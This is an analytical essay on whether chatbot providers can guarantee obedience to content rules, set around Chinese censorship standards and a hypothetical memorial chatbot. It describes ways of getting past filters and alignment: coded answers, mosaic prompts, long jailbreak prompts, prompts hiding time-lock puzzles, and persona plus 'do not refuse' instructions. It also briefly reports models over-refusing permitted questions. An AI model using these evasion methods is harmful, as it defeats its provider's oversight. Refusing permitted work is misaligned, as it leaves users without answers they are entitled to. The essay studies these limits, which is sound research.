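Anthropic's filters block some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution, and the company calls these requests its "safety margin". It made this margin wider for Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for earlier models. A wider margin catches more violations but also blocks more innocent users. Anthropic also started with a very broad biology filter, which it says allowed it to give people access to the model sooner.

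Anthropic softens the effect on users by sending many blocked requests to another model. According to its help page, classifiers check every request to Fable 5, and when they block one, the user may get an answer from the company's next most capable model. This makes sense for requests about weapons, because a weaker model is less able to help. It would not help enforce a rule about the June 4 memorial, because the weaker model can name the museum just as well.

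Telling users about a block can also require a broader filter. Anthropic at first hid the Fable 5 safeguards that covered requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said that a visible filter has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and make very few mistakes. Anthropic then called hiding the safeguards the wrong choice and made them visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives, or mistaken blocks, while the company refined its classifiers. A government that wants users to know when a service has withheld something may therefore have to accept more mistaken blocks.

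### From weapons to politics

Anthropic's published tests of these classifiers concern weapons, so they don't show directly how well such filters would enforce political or moral rules. The method would be easy to apply to such rules, though. The memorial chatbot's developers could write a constitution that restricts discussion of the memorial and the events of 1989 but permits discussion of Hong Kong's other museums. A classifier might enforce that quite well, because the subject is narrow and examples are easy to label.

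A classifier for "undermining social stability" would be much harder to train because people disagree about what the phrase covers, which also makes it hard to teach in post-training. The classifier would learn whatever meaning the model used when generating the examples. Rules against indecency or disrespect raise the same problem, since the same words may be acceptable in a novel and forbidden in an advertisement.

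Broad rules also put far more innocent requests at risk of being blocked. If one request in 1,000 comes close to the subject of chemical weapons without breaking the rule, and the filter wrongly blocks a tenth of these, it wrongly blocks 0.01% of all traffic. If one request in 20 comes close to a political rule without breaking it, and the filter wrongly blocks the same share, it wrongly blocks 0.5% of all traffic, fifty times as much. Even Anthropic's chemical weapons filter made noticeably more mistakes on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

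Success also means something different under a political rule. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise needs many detailed and correct answers to make a weapon. The most successful attacker in their test obtained six of the ten answers in full detail, which they could reasonably count as a good result for the filter. Under a rule against discussing the memorial, six answers would be six violations. Instructions for a weapon also take many sentences, which gives an output filter time to react, but a political violation can be a forbidden name that may take only two or three tokens.

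Some evidence suggests that developers can train systems for political categories. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) tested models on 2,303 questions about China's rules. Chinese models complied more than others in every category, and their lead was larger in categories such as "core socialist values" than in commercial ones. But the benchmark tested models, not filters, and a model can score well on compliance while refusing much that the rules permit. Liu and colleagues found such over-refusal in Chinese models' answers about petitions and sit-ins.

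### What the check settles

Like a phrase list, a learned classifier can give the same result for the same text every time if the provider runs it with deterministic inference and keeps the threshold fixed. As long as the code around the filter works, the provider can then promise that no text the filter rejects will stay on the screen, however much the model's answers vary.

The provider wants to promise that no text the *law* rejects will appear, and that also depends on how well the check matches the rule. Engineers can see exactly what a list checks for, but a list matches the rule badly. A classifier may match it better, but nobody can read the condition it applies. Sharma and colleagues point out that anyone can read the constitution to learn what a classifier is meant to do. Its actual behavior depends on weights learned from examples, so the difficulty in P3 also applies to the filter.

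P5 is therefore true, although filters can make violations much rarer. A filter can give consistent results and still block content that the rules allow. DeepSeek's service blocked the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai for three different models, although no content rule forbids reporting a distiller's revenue. DeepSeek's engineers could exempt annual reports from the filter, but they would then need another rule for an annual report that criticises the government.

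## Whether a guarantee is impossible in principle

The failures described so far happened in particular models and filters, and better engineering might prevent them. Several researchers have tried to prove that some failures will remain no matter how good the engineering becomes. Each proof depends on assumptions about the model, the filter or the user, so it applies to the memorial chatbot only if those assumptions hold there.

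### Programs that no checker can judge

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways of censoring a model: syntactic censorship, which judges a text by its characters (as WeChat's list did), and semantic censorship, which judges it by its meaning. They first argue that semantic censorship is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can give the right verdict in every case.

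It can be difficult to determine whether even a short program will ever print forbidden text. For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it prints a forbidden slogan and stops. Whether such a number exists has been an open question since 1742, so nobody knows whether the program will ever print the slogan.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the slogan. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then prints the slogan if the checker answers "no" and stops silently if it answers "yes". The checker would be wrong about this program either way. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

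Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem to language models in three steps:

1. A model can write programs, and a rule may forbid programs because of what they do, as a rule against malware does.
2. No algorithm can sort all programs correctly by what they do.
3. Therefore no filter can enforce such a rule correctly on every possible output.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preprint by Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), states that if a model can produce every possible text, a filter that blocks everything forbidden and nothing else exists if and only if the rule is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that lets no violation through also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. A list of banned phrases is decidable, so a perfect filter for it exists. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches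 a similar result for checks on programs that an AI system tries to run, and adds that no finite blacklist can catch every dangerous program.

The best objection is that a content regulator cares mostly about text that people read, and people can understand a sentence about the memorial without running it as a program. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this result covers only programs and doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

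Real answers also have a maximum length, so their number is finite. Amer and colleagues point out that a perfect filter therefore exists in principle, because it could be a table with a verdict for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 400 tokens per answer, the number of entries would have 1,880 digits. Nobody could write out that table, although a much shorter program might give the same verdicts. The more serious obstacle for a rule against "undermining social stability" is that nobody has decided what the verdicts should be.

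Undecidability doesn't distinguish language models from ordinary software either, because no checker can judge all ordinary programs. Engineers get around this by verifying individual programs, which doesn't require a method that works for every program. The seL4 team, for example, proved that one kernel met its specification. Engineers can also restrict what programs may do. If a program must stop within a known number of steps, a checker can run it for that long and see whether it prints the slogan. This restriction would exclude the number-searching program, because its search has no limit.

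A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes might also make them rarely, because it might err only on texts that the model almost never writes. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't establish a minimum for a filter's average error rate. But attackers can keep that rate from falling below a certain level. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and one attack in 20 succeeds, at least five requests in a million end in a violation, however well the filter handles ordinary users.

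### Codes and assembled parts

Glukhov and colleagues designed their second argument for answers of limited length. It has three premises:

1. A model can follow an instruction to write its answer in code.
2. A forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the reader can decode it.
3. The filter has no information about which codes the reader knows.

Any harmless sentence can stand for a forbidden one in some code. "The maritime museum opens at ten" could be a coded statement about 1989. A filter that checks only the answer would therefore have to block everything or allow everything.

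The second premise is much broader than most content rules. If a user has a private code in which opening hours mean something else, a regulator who looks at the screen still sees opening hours. Two friends on WeChat could agree on a code word too, so the argument applies equally to software that only carries messages. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that their strict result doesn't cover a filter that checks the request together with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. That request would contain the instruction to use a code, although the user might word it so that the filter doesn't recognise it.

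A user can also assemble forbidden content from answers to permitted requests, a method Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. If pamphlets against the government's pension plan are forbidden, someone who wants one might ask for pension statistics in one conversation, common objections to raising the retirement age in another, and advice on layout in a third. A filter that checks each conversation separately has no basis for blocking any of them.

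This works only if the user knows how the parts fit together. Every account of 1989 is made of letters, but a chatbot that supplies the alphabet hasn't told anyone what happened that year. Whether the pamphlet breaks the rule depends on what the rule prohibits. The chatbot obeyed it in all three conversations if it prohibits particular texts, but broke it if it prohibits helping people produce such texts. A library that lent the same person three books might also break the second version of the rule.

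### A long enough prompt

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) concludes that, within its framework, if post-training makes a behaviour rare but leaves it with some positive probability, a long enough prompt can make the model likely to produce it. Training would then not be enough unless it removed the behaviour completely.

They treat the model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well. Before anyone types anything, the bad component has a small weight α and the good one has the rest. A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If s is the prompt, and P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities that the bad and good components would have written it, the new odds are

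$$\frac{\text{weight of bad component}}{\text{weight of good component}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour if the bad component is much more likely than the good one to write it. Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by about 148 (e⁵). The odds in its favour are about 3 to 1 after three sentences and 485 to 1 after four. If better training cut α to one in a trillion, the attacker would need about three more sentences.

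The proof requires more than a positive probability of bad behavior. Any model can be divided mathematically into two components, but Wolf and colleagues also assume that the bad component keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt, and that the two components remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. A chatbot might instead answer a forbidden question at random once in a million times, whatever the user types. No prompt can raise that probability, and the theorem doesn't apply because the chatbot has no persistent bad component for a prompt to bring out.

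It is unclear whether real models satisfy the assumptions. Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. They could not extract its components, so they retrained a copy to show the opposite of "agreeableness" and used it as a substitute for the bad component. When they gave the original model text written by the copy, a few sentences turned its behaviour negative, roughly as the theory predicted. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

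These results support the general mechanism, since prompts shifted the model step by step towards the unwanted behaviour, but they don't show that the model contains a component like the one in the proof. Agreeableness is also very different from refusing to discuss a subject, and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

Even if the theorem applies, it shows that a successful prompt exists, but finding one may be hard. Wolf and colleagues build their prompt by sampling text from the bad component, which an attacker can only approximate. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 is therefore compatible with the theorem. A provider can also limit prompt length, which Wolf and colleagues say might work as a safeguard in theory, or put a filter in front of the model, which their framework does not include.

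The theorem headed "Jailbreak is unavoidable" in *Mission Impossible* (2024) also depends on an assumption about the attacker, namely that rewording a request can move the model's output a limited distance towards harmful answers. The paper derives a minimum probability that the attacker will find a jailbreak, and this minimum rises with the distance. A provider could dispute the assumption, or try to make the distance smaller.

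### Filters weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that a filter in front of the model, one possible answer to Wolf and colleagues, can fail if it is weaker than the model. Weaker here means that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights while in use, though its developers may have trained it by trying prompts on the model. Restricting the argument to weaker filters is reasonable, because a company with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter as its chatbot.

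The argument relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long, predictable amount of computing to solve. One kind uses repeated squaring. For example, squaring 2 ten times, and keeping only the remainder on division by 77 after each step, gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace the ten squarings with one small calculation, 2⁴ = 16. Anyone can factor 77, but real puzzles use numbers too large to factor and far more squarings. Cryptographers believe, but haven't proved, that without the factors there is no shortcut for these puzzles, even with many computers working at once.

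With such puzzles, the proof has three steps:

1. An attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle, which takes little computing.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. There are many ways to word an ordinary question, so the choice of words can carry hidden data.
3. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and answer the request. The filter doesn't, and to it the prompt looks like any other.

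Ball and colleagues conclude that, for some models, no filter weaker than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The model in their proof was built to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and carry out the instructions they contain, which no ordinary chatbot is known to do. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore broader than this theorem supports.

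Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, by exploiting a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical oddity. This is a good reason for a company to be careful with a model from a developer it doesn't trust, but a weaker one if the company trained the model itself and has no reason to hide a puzzle-solver in it.

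Ball and colleagues' result for output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it assumes that harm is hard to recognise in the text. Their example is a complicated business plan that would subtly exclude certain clients. They say that output filters are trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. An answer that names the June 4 memorial is easy to recognise. A text that breaks a rule about social stability is more like the business plan, because its effect on society may not be visible in its words.

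The theorems also don't rule out filters that use the model's internal computations, as Anthropic's probe does, but they don't show that such filters work. Ball and colleagues' paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) tested whether similar limits appear in practice. It varied how many queries a filter could make and found that some harmful answers still got past several types of filter in several models. But it identified harm by keywords, a crude measure, and testing particular filters can't show that no better filter is possible.

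### Defences that come with a proof

Other researchers have tried to prove that a defence works. Many of these defences, called certified defences, use smoothing, in which a program makes several altered copies of the user's input, runs the model on each and combines the results. If a jailbreak depends on an exact string of characters, it will fail in most of the altered copies.

SmoothLLM, the first of these defences to have a formal certificate, changes individual characters. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, because the success rate of jailbreaks falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the jailbreak then fails with at least a stated probability. The new certificate is more realistic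 but gives only a probability that the defence will work.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, randomly remove parts of the user's text and train the model to cope with the gaps. On Llama-3, their method cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. Their certificate covers every variant that differs from the input in no more than a calculated number of places. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses the theory of smoothing defences in general, and reports that its own version also works against adaptive attacks.

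A radius measured in changed words doesn't correspond to a difference in meaning. "What is the June 4 memorial?" and "Which museum in Hong Kong remembers the students of 1989?" have almost no words in common, so a certificate for the first question probably wouldn't cover the second. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning but would stay well inside the radius. These certificates are useful against attacks that make small changes to a text, but a content rule also has to hold when the text is completely reworded.

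*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) instead considers chatbots restricted to a narrow purpose, such as customer support, and calculates an upper limit on the probability that the chatbot will write something outside its subject. The limit holds even for prompts designed to break it, which makes it much stronger than a failure rate measured on ordinary questions. But it only limits the probability, and a chatbot can stay on its subject and still break the law. For example, a certified guide to Hong Kong's museums could mention the memorial without leaving its subject.

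### A service with pre-approved answers

A provider can get a full guarantee by restricting the service further. Glukhov and colleagues suggest limiting a model to a small set of pre-approved texts, which people can check one by one.

Suppose the company replaces its memorial chatbot with a museum guide that has 1,000 stored answers, all approved by its lawyers. The model reads the visitor's question and outputs a number from 1 to 1,000. A short ordinary program then displays the answer with that number, or a standard apology if the model outputs anything else. The company can now guarantee that no unapproved text will appear. Chance, a jailbreak or altered weights might change which answer the visitor gets, but they can't add an answer to the list. The guarantee depends on the lawyers' judgement and the short program, which is simple enough for engineers to verify.

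An approved answer can still cause trouble in context. "Yes, that is correct" looks harmless in a list of approved answers, but in a conversation it confirms whatever the visitor has just typed. Glukhov and colleagues note that a provider could check every combination of question and answer, but that there may be far too many to check in practice. The company could instead approve only answers that make complete sense on their own, such as "The maritime museum opens at ten".

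Even those answers can carry forbidden information if visitors can type freely. Glukhov and colleagues show that two permitted answers are enough in the worst case, because a capable model could use one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and spell out any text over many conversations. The service would still satisfy a rule about what it displays, since every answer is approved, but it would not satisfy a rule about what visitors can learn.

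To prevent this, the company could make visitors choose from a menu of approved questions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the company could then work out every answer in advance and serve the answers from a table. Its engineers could inspect and correct the table as easily as WeChat's list, but the service would no longer use a language model.

Templates are less restrictive. The guide might use "[Museum] opens at [time]" and fill the blanks from a database the company has checked. This keeps the guarantee as long as staff approve either every possible combination or a rule they can verify. If the model can write any text in a blank, the guarantee no longer holds.

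A service like this can enforce a very strict rule, but it can't translate a letter or help with an essay on pensions. The conclusion that no provider can guarantee obedience therefore applies only to services in which the model writes its own answers.

The restriction blocks more ordinary answers when users' questions are more varied. Amer and colleagues prove that for any share of ordinary answers short of 100%, some finite list of texts covers that share. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on the list lets no violation through and rarely blocks an ordinary answer. Visitors to a museum ask much the same questions every day, so a list of 1,000 answers might cover most of them. But users of a general assistant bring their own letters, essays and problems, so nearly every answer is a text that nobody has written before.

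## What a test can certify

A company can't limit a general chatbot to approved answers, and nobody has a proof that such a chatbot will follow a content rule in everything it might write. But the company can estimate how often the chatbot will break the rule in public use by asking it many questions and counting the violations.

### What 2,000 clean answers show

Suppose the company with the memorial chatbot asks it 2,000 questions and finds no violations. If the chatbot breaks the rule with probability p on each question, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)^2000. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which a clean result is only 5% likely:

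$$(1-p)^{2000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/2000} \approx 0.0015$$

A chatbot with a violation rate above 0.15% would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time. At 10 million requests a day, a rate of 0.15% would still mean 15,000 violations a day. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 2,000 questions are too few to show that.

After a clean test, the upper limit on the violation rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many questions. To be equally confident of no more than 15 violations a day, the company would need about two million clean answers. No number of tests lowers the limit to zero, so testing can support a promise about the violation rate but can't guarantee that the model will never break the rule.

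### What an average hides

A violation rate is an average over many questions, and two chatbots with the same average can fail in different ways. An erratic chatbot might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking the rule each time anyone asks a forbidden question. A consistent chatbot might always break the rule on one particular question in every 1,000 forbidden questions and never on the others. A tester who asks each of 2,000 forbidden questions once would expect about two violations from either chatbot.

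A user who repeats one question 1,000 times to the erratic chatbot will probably get a violation:

$$1 - (1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.632$$

That is a 63% chance. Repeating a question to the consistent chatbot doesn't change the answer, but anyone who finds its weak question can publish it, and the question will then work for everybody. Testers can tell the two chatbots apart by asking each question many times, which also keeps them from being misled by the atypical single answers that Larsen found.

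Providers can limit repeated attempts. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a document from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, requires measures such as suspending the service for users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. Five attempts on the erratic chatbot have a 0.5% chance of success, but 200 users with five attempts each have the same combined chance, 63%, as one user with 1,000. The limit also counts only requests that the service recognises as forbidden.

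### When the calculation fails

The 0.15% limit assumes that the tests are independent and that the questions resemble a random sample of what users ask.

Suppose the 2,000 questions consist of 200 questions, each worded ten ways. If the chatbot treats all ten wordings of a question alike, the company has run only 200 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 1.5%.

Finding realistic questions is harder. If one request in 1,000 concerns a forbidden subject, a random sample of 2,000 real requests will contain only about two, so a clean result is almost no evidence of how the chatbot handles that subject. The company would do better to test forbidden subjects separately. If the chatbot gives 2,000 clean answers to realistic questions on those subjects, the 0.15% limit applies only to requests of that kind. At 10,000 such requests a day, there could still be up to 15 violations daily.

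An adversary breaks both assumptions by choosing wordings that seem likely to work and adapting them after each refusal. Suppose only one wording in a million gets past the chatbot's refusals. A random test of 2,000 wordings has a 0.2% chance of including it, but attackers who have that wording will get a violation almost every time they use it.

### Forecasting rare failures

A company can learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each question is to produce a violation. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each question would produce forbidden content, even when that probability was tiny. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of questions increases.

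Let Q(n) be the probability that only one question in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues found that, roughly,

$$-\log_{10} Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where C and k are constants that they fitted to the ten riskiest questions in the test. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 produces a violation once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 once in 10,000 tries. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will fall by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

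| Questions | Chance of a violation from the riskiest question | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In this invented example, a company that saw no violations in its test of 1,000 questions would still have a warning that a larger public will probably find a question that often gets the model to break the rule.

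Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 questions to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

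Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a program can compute directly from the token probabilities. But a real answer can express the same content in many ways, so in a smaller experiment the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each question, which takes far more computing. In that experiment, 75% of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest question would succeed in more than half of attempts.

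The total risk can also be high when no single question is risky. If users ask a million different questions and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a violation, the chance of at least one violation is again 63%.

The method reduces the number of tests a company needs, but it assumes that the public will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers. They checked forecasts only for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, while a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many questions as the test.

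### The error rates China's standard allows

Chinese standards set numerical limits on how often a model may fail. TC260 introduced the limits below in its 2024 document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, kept them (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). It took effect in November 2025, though it is formally only a recommendation. Both documents list the same 31 risks.

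| Category | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
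| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers | 20 |

The provider builds three banks of questions. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. A refusal bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and an answer bank has at least 500 that it should not refuse. The answer bank tests for over-blocking and must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Under the 2025 standard, the provider must update all three at least once a month.

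| Test | Minimum sample | Threshold | Failures a passing model may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 questions in each check | At least 90% | 100 in 1,000 |
| Refusals of questions from the refusal bank | 300 questions | At least 95% | 15 in 300 |
| Refusals of questions from the answer bank | 300 questions | At most 5% | 15 in 300 |

People check the answers to one random sample of questions from the main bank, and software checks the answers to at least one more sample, drawn separately. The standard also uses sampling for training data. When people inspect 4,000 items, it allows up to 4% of them to contain illegal or unhealthy information.

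Neither document requires a model that never fails. The main text of the 2025 standard requires models to refuse all obviously extreme questions and answer all others. But the test in its appendix allows a model to answer up to 5% of the questions it should refuse and to refuse up to 5% of those it should answer.

A model with a 10% failure rate in the main test should break the rules in fewer than one in ten public answers, because most users don't ask questions as sensitive as those in the test. If one request in 1,000 resembled the test questions, a model that barely passed would produce about 1,000 violations in 10 million daily requests. The threshold applies to the model's original output, before any filtering or other processing, so the complete service may do better.

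Chance can also help a weak model pass. If the company draws its 300 questions from a large refusal bank, a model that refuses 94% of the bank's questions will meet the 95% threshold about 28% of the time. The testing rules set a minimum sample size but don't limit how many samples a provider may draw.

### Who runs the tests

Under TC260-003, the provider can run the tests itself or hire an outside agency. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk under the pseudonym Bit Wise, reports that almost every developer runs its own tests. In that case, the report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legality. A provider can report that it fails some requirements if it explains why, and the report then concludes that the service partially meets the requirements.

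The Chinese authorities test models too. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 about how companies register their models. The lawyers said companies give test accounts to provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company may have to retrain its model several times before the regulator is satisfied. The regulator doesn't publish what it tests, but The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, citing the *Financial Times*, describes questions about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping, along with a review of training data and safety procedures.

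Provincial regulators often want better results than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services. Bit Wise reports that NetEase advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%, which still allows an error rate of up to 3%.

The authorities tolerate a much lower failure rate once the public is using a service. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, describes a September 2025 TC260 guide to emergencies, under which providers should report serious incidents, such as grave violations of core socialist values, immediately if there are five within 24 hours, if more than 10,000 users are affected, or if the incidents may harm society. At 10 million requests a day, a service would need a rate below one in two million to stay under five incidents. Showing this would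 take about six million clean answers. The comparison is rough, since a single bad answer may not be a serious incident, but the test before launch is far too small to show that a service will stay below this limit.

### How 20 models performed

Cui, Fang and colleagues at Tongji University in Shanghai tested 20 models with 2,303 questions in Chinese for *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (2026). They took 2,100 questions from a published test suite and wrote 203 about China's constitution.

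Five of the 11 models from outside China met the compliance threshold. Claude-4.5 complied in 98.3% of cases, slightly more than Qwen3 at 98.0%. Two older Chinese models, DeepSeek-7B and Yi-34B, scored 86.4% and 73.2%. A model can therefore pass such a test without being developed for Chinese rules, perhaps because many of the 31 risks, such as defamation and discrimination, concern developers everywhere.

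Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, using guidance that another model had drawn from legal experts' corrections. To check the judges, three legal experts labelled the answers to 249 questions. The judges' majority verdict on whether an answer complied matched the experts' majority verdict 98.8% of the time.

Accuracy alone can make a judge look better than it is. One of the three models, judging alone and without the experts' corrections, was 94.4% accurate but found only 59.1% of the violations. The published figures imply there were 22 violations and the model missed nine. If a company used this judge and found no violations in 2,000 answers, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be about 0.25%, instead of the 0.15% for a judge that catches every violation.

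The experts also disagreed with each other. Cui and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

P is the share of pairs of verdicts that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The experts' kappa was only 0.61.

Suppose the kappa of 0.61 describes a simple choice between compliant and non-compliant, and each expert found violations in about 9% of answers, as the majority did. Two experts would then agree about 94% of the time, compared with 84% by chance. They would disagree on about 6% of answers, which is a lot when only 9% are violations. A model near the 90% threshold could pass or fail depending on which experts judged it, and more questions wouldn't settle the disagreement.

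### What one added instruction did

Bit Wise notes that the question-bank tests in a 2024 draft of the national standard didn't require attempts to jailbreak the model. Cui and colleagues added instructions to their questions, first telling the model to adopt a persona hostile to the rules, then also telling it not to refuse. The table shows average compliance.

| Models | Original questions | Persona | Persona and instruction not to refuse |
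|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.0% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Other | 88.6% | 75.4% | 61.4% |

The persona made the Chinese models slightly more compliant, apparently because it raised their refusal rate from 80.3% to 98.0%. When the researchers added the instruction not to refuse, the Chinese models' average stayed just above the standard's 90% threshold, but their violation rate was three times as high as at the start. The other models began just below the threshold and ended almost 29 points below it.

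An average of 90.6% may include individual models that fall below 90%. The paper doesn't give the number of models and questions these averages cover, so the Chinese models' narrow margin may not be meaningful. The larger drop is harder to dismiss. It came from fixed additions to the questions, so an adaptive attack would probably lower compliance further.

### When the model or the questions change

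A test result applies only to the version the company tested. An update can change answers that seem unrelated to it, as López-Ávila and colleagues found. The 2025 standard requires providers to have a procedure for repeating their safety assessment after "important" updates. Bit Wise points out that the draft gave little indication of which updates count as important.

Even a repeated test can miss a harmful change. If an update raises the violation rate from 0.05% to 0.15%, a test with 2,000 questions will find one violation on average before the update and three afterwards. Chance alone often produces a difference that small. The filters also change, because providers must update their list of forbidden keywords at least weekly.

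A developer can also train a model on published questions. The model may then learn the expected answers and do well on those questions but badly on new ones about the same subjects. The 2,100 questions that Cui and colleagues took from the published suite came from Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard.

The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If the developer retests with the same questions, the second score mostly measures how well the model learned them. Monthly updates to the banks help only if the developer, which writes the new questions itself, doesn't train the model on them before the test.

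The government's unpublished questions are a better check, but companies can prepare for those too. A TelecomLive article summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report describes agencies that coach companies for the official test. Some of this preparation may make a model follow the rules better in general, but a higher score doesn't show whether that has happened.

In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had started building a new benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and false answers. The authorities could publish some of its questions and keep similar ones secret. If a model did much better on the published questions, that would probably mean its developer had trained it on them, and the score on the secret questions would be a better guide to how the model behaves in public use.

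## What the law can demand of a provider

Testing can support a promise that a chatbot rarely breaks a content rule. Whether that promise satisfies the law depends on which of three duties the law imposes:

- A duty of result requires that forbidden content never appear. Any violation is a breach, however careful the provider was.
- A duty of care requires reasonable measures against forbidden content. A provider that took them has complied, even if some violations still occur.
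- A duty of procedure requires certain steps, such as filing documents, running tests or correcting faults. A provider that took the steps has complied, whatever the chatbot writes.

A provider of a general chatbot cannot be sure of meeting a duty of result, because the result depends on what the model outputs, but it can be sure of meeting a duty of procedure, such as filing documents, because its staff do that work themselves.

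### Who pays for the remaining violations

A government can impose a duty of result even if nobody can fully meet it. The duty then works like a charge on violations. Suppose a chatbot feature earns its provider 2,000 yuan a day and answers a million messages, and ten of the answers break the rule. If the regulator detects one violation in 100 and the average penalty is 30,000 yuan, the expected daily cost is

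$$10 \times 0.01 \times 30{,}000 = 3{,}000 \text{ yuan}$$

The provider therefore loses 1,000 yuan a day on the feature. A filter that caught half the violations would reduce the expected penalties to 1,500 yuan, but the provider should still withdraw the feature unless the filter costs less than 500 yuan a day. Blocking permitted answers loses the provider money only if it drives customers away, which is why Liu and colleagues expected strict rules to cause over-blocking.

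Under a duty of care, a provider with a good enough filter isn't liable for the five violations a day that still get through, so whoever they harm, such as a person the chatbot defames, bears the loss. A single bad answer is weak evidence that the provider breached its duty, because even a well-protected model will produce some. The regulator has to look at the provider's failure rate and at what other providers achieve.

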